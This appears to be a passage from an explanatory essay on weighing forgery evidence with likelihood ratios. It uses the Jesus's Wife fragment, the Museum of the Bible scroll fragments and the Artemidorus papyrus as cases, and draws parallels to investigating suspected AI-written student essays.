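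Nobody knows the corresponding figure for papyri. Markers of Authenticity's *Version 2 of the Forging Antiquity Database* (2026) reports 561 known forgeries, up from 214 in 2019. The increase came largely from Richard Bott's doctoral research on the history of collecting forged papyri, so it mostly reflects a more thorough search. For medieval documents, Anthony Grafton estimated that perhaps half the legal documents from the Merovingian period, when the Franks ruled Gaul, are fakes, as are perhaps two-thirds of the documents issued to clergy before 1100. A historian should start with far more doubt about one of these documents than about a tax receipt from an excavation.

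An investigator who has no reliable figure for how common forgeries are can try several and see whether the conclusion changes. If only one scrap in 20 is forged, ink over a torn edge, with a likelihood ratio of 300, still raises the probability of forgery from 5 to about 94 per cent. A false ownership paper, with a ratio of 1.5, raises it only to about 7 per cent.

### Signs that could serve either side

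Scholars who argue about forgeries rarely give a likelihood ratio, even a rough one. Timo Paananen (2019), in *A Study in Authenticity*, notes that comparing a suspect item with genuine ones works reasonably well for poor forgeries, and he has looked for stricter criteria for skilful ones. His main requirement is that a criterion should not support a claim and its opposite equally well.

An excavation record can help distinguish a genuine object from a forgery, because whether archaeologists dug the object up is a matter of fact, but calling an object "too good to be true" does not help. In 1960 Gilbert Bagnani mocked experts who call an object fake whether it resembles countless others or none, and whether it confirms a theory or disproves it. A sign that is equally likely in a genuine object and a forgery has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence for either.

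Paananen also objects to a habit he calls "What would a forger do?", in which a scholar imagines being the forger and finds a story that explains whatever is on the papyrus. When examiners of the Jesus's Wife fragment found no sign that anyone had written on damaged papyrus, Gesine Schenke Robinson replied that a determined forger could have folded loose fibres over fresh ink or pulled some off afterwards. Javier Martínez went further with Hippias of Elis, who compiled a list of Olympic victors in the fifth century BC. Martínez thinks Hippias made victors up. When he found that Hippias's home city appeared neither too often nor too seldom in the list, he credited this to the forger's skill, which makes it hard to think of a frequency that would have counted in Hippias's favour.

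Paananen would ask instead whether anyone can distinguish the artefact from a genuine one. If a forger and an ordinary accident would leave the same ink on the same fibres, he says, the ink can only be evidence of authenticity. That goes slightly too far, because a feature that forgers can easily produce is evidence for neither side.

Imagining how a forger might work helps in estimating how many forgeries would pass a test. Critics of the Jesus's Wife fragment were right that somebody could have written in soot ink on old papyrus, which was a good reason to give the laboratory results little weight. But showing that a forgery was possible only weakens the case for authenticity and is not evidence that anyone forged the document.

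It is easy to make the same mistake with AI and leave students unable to produce evidence of innocence. A teacher may treat em dashes as a sign of a chatbot, then assume that an essay without them has been cleaned up by the student. She may suspect a smooth version history, and also a messy one because a careful cheat would add false starts.

### Davis's list and two kinds of outcome

In *Caves of Dispute*, Davis (2017) described what the new Dead Sea Scroll fragments had in common. They were tiny, dark and made of poor material. The handwriting was crude, with bleeding letters and crooked lines. They contained a surprising amount of biblical text, and some agreed with corrections modern scholars had proposed.

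Paananen strongly suspected that Davis was right but criticised him for never saying how much each feature should count. Small size and dark colour should count for little, because many genuine scroll fragments are small and dark too. A mark on a scrap of the Book of Nehemiah could be much more important. The fragment's editors read it as a clumsy letter *vav*, but Davis thought it looked like a small raised Greek alpha, a reference sign from Rudolf Kittel's 1937 edition of the Hebrew Bible. A *vav* would prove almost nothing, but if Davis was right, the mark practically proves forgery, because no ancient scribe would have copied a modern editor's reference sign.

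The list led to the right conclusion. In 2017 Davis judged at least six of the Museum of the Bible's 13 published fragments to be forgeries, according to The Times of Israel's *Scholars rush to check authenticity*, and two years later outside investigators rejected all sixteen in the collection. But the investigators had also found ink over torn edges, so their verdict doesn't show that size and colour were good signs of forgery. Davis's evidence justified his request that scholars stop treating the fragments as ancient and look urgently into their provenance.

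A similar accumulation of details led scholars to suspect a letter attributed to Clement of Alexandria, a Christian writer of about AD 200. It quotes a longer version of Mark's Gospel. The American historian Morton Smith found the letter in 1958 at the monastery of Mar Saba, near Jerusalem, copied by hand into a printed book of 1646. In 2005 Stephen Carlson argued that Smith had forged it, and several prominent scholars considered the matter settled.

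As part of his argument, Carlson explained how Smith could have smuggled the book in. It was small, the monks would have worried more about books leaving than arriving, and the cover and first pages, where an owner might have written his name, were missing. All of this is just as likely if it was an old monastery book that had lost its cover. Carlson also claimed to find allusions to Smith's name in the letter. Paananen dismissed such theories as based on "imagined clues and codes" and concluded that the letter is not a fake, according to the University of Helsinki's *Doctoral dissertation*. The manuscript has been missing since the early 1990s, so nobody can test its ink, and scholars still disagree about it.

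The Dead Sea Scrolls are a clearer case of mistaken suspicion. They are genuine, but some scholars doubted them throughout the 1950s, when finding caves full of ancient Hebrew scrolls seemed implausible.

### The Artemidorus papyrus

In 2004 the Compagnia di San Paolo, a foundation in Turin, paid the dealer Serop Simonian €2.75 million for a papyrus roll about two and a half metres long. The front has five incomplete columns of Greek about geography, an unfinished map, and sketches of heads, hands and feet. The back is covered with labelled drawings of real and imaginary animals. Part of the text closely matches a surviving quotation from Artemidorus of Ephesus, who wrote a geography of the known world around 100 BC.

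Claudio Gallazzi, Bärbel Kramer and Salvatore Settis published the roll in 2008 as an ancient document. By then the classicist Luciano Canfora had spent two years arguing that it was a fake. He named Constantine Simonides, the nineteenth-century forger of the Liverpool papyri, as its maker.

**The case for an ancient roll.** Rathbone (2012), who reviewed three books on the dispute, gives the radiocarbon date as about 40 BC to AD 130 and says the ink is the expected carbon type. A dealer's workshop in Germany had extracted the roll from a lump of glued scraps that also contained 25 documents, apparently from the later first century AD. Rathbone thinks these would have been hard to forge and not worth the trouble. He finds it easier to believe in a muddled ownership story than in a forger who filled a long blank roll with elaborate work and then had it torn up and hidden among scraps.

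At some point the papyrus became damp, and ink from each side left mirror images on the other. Hammerstaedt, in *The status quaestionis of the Artemidorus Papyrus*, points out that these marks are at regular distances from the originals, so the papyrus was rolled up when it got damp. He doubts that a modern forger could have rolled such fragile material tightly enough. Giambattista D'Alessio used the marks to show that the editors had put the pieces in the wrong order.

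The strongest argument against Simonides as the forger is the way thousands are written in the text. Its distances along the Spanish coast use a rare form of the Greek sign *sampi*. Modern scholars learned of this system only from inscriptions that a French excavation began to uncover near Miletus in 1896, and the first published explanation appeared in 1907. Simonides had died by 1890. Canfora and his pupil Giuseppe Carlucci dispute the argument, but Rathbone calls their reply desperate.

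Janko (2009), in *The Artemidorus Papyrus*, makes the case for a forgery and argues that the content must decide the matter, because a forger could obtain old papyrus and make old-fashioned ink. The columns on the nature of geography are written in repetitive, barely intelligible Greek, with spelling errors typical of Byzantine or modern writers. The page layout is inconsistent. Simonides knew ancient geography well, had already forged a geographical work, and had access to Joseph Mayer's collection in Liverpool, which reportedly included blank rolls.

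Canfora's main historical objection is that the text places all of Lusitania, roughly modern Portugal, in one of Rome's two Spanish provinces. Rome did not finish conquering Lusitania until the time of Augustus, decades after Artemidorus wrote. Janko adds that the handwriting closely matches that of a Herculaneum papyrus, and that the forger could have copied engravings of it published in 1863. But he admits that none of Simonides's known papyri have such elegant writing, and that there is little evidence Simonides could draw so well.

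The handwriting fails Paananen's test because the engravings reproduce real rolls from the first century BC, so a genuine roll of about that date should resemble them too. The drawings raise the same problem. Canfora compared one of the drawn hands with hands painted by Raphael, which have the index finger spread in the same way, but Settis (2019), in *Comparanda*, found the same pose in wall paintings at Pompeii and in a drawing on a papyrus from Oxyrhynchus.

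The bad Greek is better evidence, but it may have an ancient explanation. Rathbone thinks scholars should consider an Egyptian author writing in his second language, since Egyptian scribes tended to leave out the small linking words that Greek requires. He answers the Lusitania objection by arguing that a Spanish "province" around 100 BC was only the loosely defined area where a governor had authority, and that a Roman general celebrated a triumph over the Lusitanians in 98 BC. Hammerstaedt instead solves the problem by changing one word of the text. The defenders don't agree on a solution, though Rathbone's doesn't require changing the text.

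Much of the dispute comes from treating three claims as one. Rathbone, for example, believes the roll is ancient but that Artemidorus did not write all of its text. The roll could also be a forgery by someone other than Simonides. If the discovery dates are right, the numbers rule out Simonides, but they are much weaker evidence against a forger working after 1907.

In December 2018, after a five-year investigation prompted by a complaint from Canfora, Turin's chief prosecutor, Armando Spataro, announced that the papyrus was a forgery. According to Finestre sull'Arte's *Papyrus of Artemidorus fake*, he considered this "abundantly proven" but had not ordered an expert technical report because the time limit for prosecuting the sale had expired. Newspapers reported traces of zinc and the wrong kind of ink. Tommy Wasserman asked Canfora where he could read the tests, and reported in Evangelical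 Textual Criticism's *Papyrus Artemidorus in news again* (2018) that Canfora knew only what the newspapers had reported.

On the television programme *Report*, Cecilia Hausmann, a restorer at the Italian state institute that treated the roll, later gave more specific reasons for doubt. According to Finestre sull'Arte's *Papyrus of Artemidorus, Report exclusively reveals analysis on work*, she said some figures were unaffected by folds they crossed, as if someone had drawn them on papyrus that was already damaged. She also considered the ink too pure to be ancient and said it contained hexagonal diamond, a form of carbon that industry began producing around the nineteenth century.

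The diamond would be as damaging as the anatase in the Vinland Map if it is in the ink and did not come from later handling. The folds would also be strong evidence, for the same reason as ink over a torn edge. The purity of the ink means much less without measurements from many ancient inks. *Does the Artemidorus papyrus have multiple lives?* (Capone, Biocca and colleagues, 2021), a published study involving the institute's chemists, reports the same inks all over the roll and presents this as evidence against the editors' theory that people had used it in three separate periods. Even if the roll was used in only one period, the matching inks do not show whether that period was ancient or modern.

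Neither side has conceded. Settis wrote in 2019 that there was no reason to doubt the roll. *Lo strano caso del cinghiale dello 'Zaffiro di Costanzo'* (Ortoleva 2026) interprets some of the roll's animals by comparing them with the images and inscription on an ancient sapphire. The published evidence favours an ancient roll and counts heavily against Simonides as the forger. Full publication of the institute's results on the folds and the diamond could reverse the first judgement.

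### When weak signs add up

Several weak signs can make a strong case if they are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. Five independent signs, each twice as likely in a forgery as in a genuine piece, are together 32 times as likely in a forgery (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). If all five have the same cause, they are together still only twice as likely.

The tests on the Jesus's Wife fragment show why it matters whether tests are independent. Suppose that genuine pieces always pass radiocarbon dating, infrared spectroscopy and Raman spectroscopy. Suppose also that half of all forgeries use old papyrus and soot ink and always pass all three tests, while the other half always fail them. Passing any one test then gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of authenticity. Treating the three tests as independent would give a combined ratio of 8, but the same forgeries pass all three,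 so the true combined ratio is 2.

Davis's signs overlap in a similar way, because a forger who buys cheap ancient scraps will get small, dark, damaged material that is hard to write on neatly. The stronger case against the Museum of the Bible's fragments, which Nongbri called cumulative, combined signs with different causes. Ink on a torn edge shows that someone wrote after the papyrus tore, and agreement with a printed edition shows what they copied.

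When a teacher suspects that a student used AI to write an essay, the teacher's feeling that the prose sounds artificial and a detector's flag both depend on style. Invented references and a version history in which the essay appears all at once come from other parts of the work, so they add more to the case.

An examiner who searches long enough will find suspicious details in almost any document. If 20 unrelated features each occur by chance in one genuine document in 10, an examiner who checks a genuine document for all 20 has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. An honest report of suspicious features therefore also lists those the examiner checked and found normal.

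### Reading results with a conclusion in mind

King and her colleagues interpreted unfavourable results on the Jesus's Wife fragment more leniently than favourable ones, though they did not fake or hide any. They reasonably attributed the first radiocarbon date, from before Christ, to contamination. When the second was centuries later than King had proposed, she revised her dating and still considered the fragment authentic.

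It is hard to say what date would have persuaded King's team that the fragment was a forgery. If a believer can reconcile every possible result with authenticity, a favourable result does not strengthen the case for it.

The critics had made up their minds early too. Some were suspicious within minutes of seeing the photographs, and Tony Burke recalls that after three days it was hard to find a defender apart from King and the experts she had consulted. They were right, but a genuine gospel with the same surprising line might have met the same reaction. The general mood can also affect experts' judgments. Frank Moore Cross, the scholar of ancient scripts, accepted a small inscribed ivory pomegranate as authentic in 1984, but found serious problems in its lettering in the early 2000s, when forgery scandals were in the news.

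The simplest protection is to write down beforehand what each possible result would mean. King could have stated that any papyrus made after a certain century would count as evidence of forgery. A laboratory can also test the disputed piece among others without knowing which one is disputed. A head of department who suspects a student can give a colleague five essays from the same class, without naming the suspect, and ask which seem odd.

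### An order of work

An investigator should start with checks that are cheap, leave the document undamaged and could produce decisive evidence. For a papyrus:

1. Ask for the ownership history, and look for a dated record that the seller did not control.
2. Compare the text with printed and online editions, including their misprints and line breaks.
3. Compare the handwriting with securely dated papyri and with other pieces from the same owner.
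4. Look through a microscope for ink in cracks, on dirt or over torn edges.
5. Analyse the ink, with known forgeries as well as genuine pieces for comparison.
6. Use radiocarbon dating last, because it destroys part of the sheet.

For a suspected AI text:

1. Find the rule that applied to the writer, and decide whether it forbids AI wording, AI ideas or only undisclosed use.
2. Check the references, names and facts.
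3. Run one detector with published error rates on a passage of several hundred words, and record its version. Then run it on similar texts from before ChatGPT.
4. Ask the writer for drafts, version history and copies that other people received at the time.
5. Discuss the content with the writer.
6. Ask for a watermark check if the AI company offers one.

If the suspected document is an invoice or certificate, the supposed issuer comes before all of this.

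An investigator needs stronger evidence to accuse someone publicly than to suspect them privately, because a public accusation can end a career even if it turns out to be wrong.

| Step | Evidence for a papyrus | Evidence for an AI text | What the investigator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | No find-spot, crude writing or a surprising text | Stock phrases, or a flag on a short passage | Check further and tell nobody outside the inquiry |
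| Inquiry | A false ownership paper, or one odd agreement with a modern edition | A flag on a long passage from a detector that rarely flags similar human texts, or several invented references | Ask the owner or writer for records and an explanation, without any penalty |
| Accusation | Two independent signs that genuine pieces almost never have, such as copied line breaks and ink over a torn edge | A flag and strong evidence that does not depend on style, such as a chat log containing the text | State the exact charge, disclose the evidence and allow an appeal |

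The university example shows why a detector's flag alone should lead only to an inquiry. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, 9 of its 99 flagged students were innocent. Suppose the university then looked at drafts, and cheats were 20 times as likely as honest students to have an essay appear all at once. For a flagged student with such an essay, the odds of AI use would rise from 10:1 to 200:1. The NeurIPS chairs rejected 77 papers on a Pangram score alone, though a long paper with nearly every passage flagged is stronger evidence than one flagged essay.

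An accuser should also claim no more than the evidence supports. Copied line breaks do not show who made a papyrus, just as a chat log does not show whether a co-author knew about the chat.

Some inquiries will end without enough evidence to accuse anyone or to clear the document, and the investigator can then say so. The Egyptian Museum in Turin eventually displayed the Artemidorus papyrus with a notice about the serious doubts over its authenticity. A teacher who can't establish whether AI wrote an essay can mark it as it stands and set the next one under supervision.
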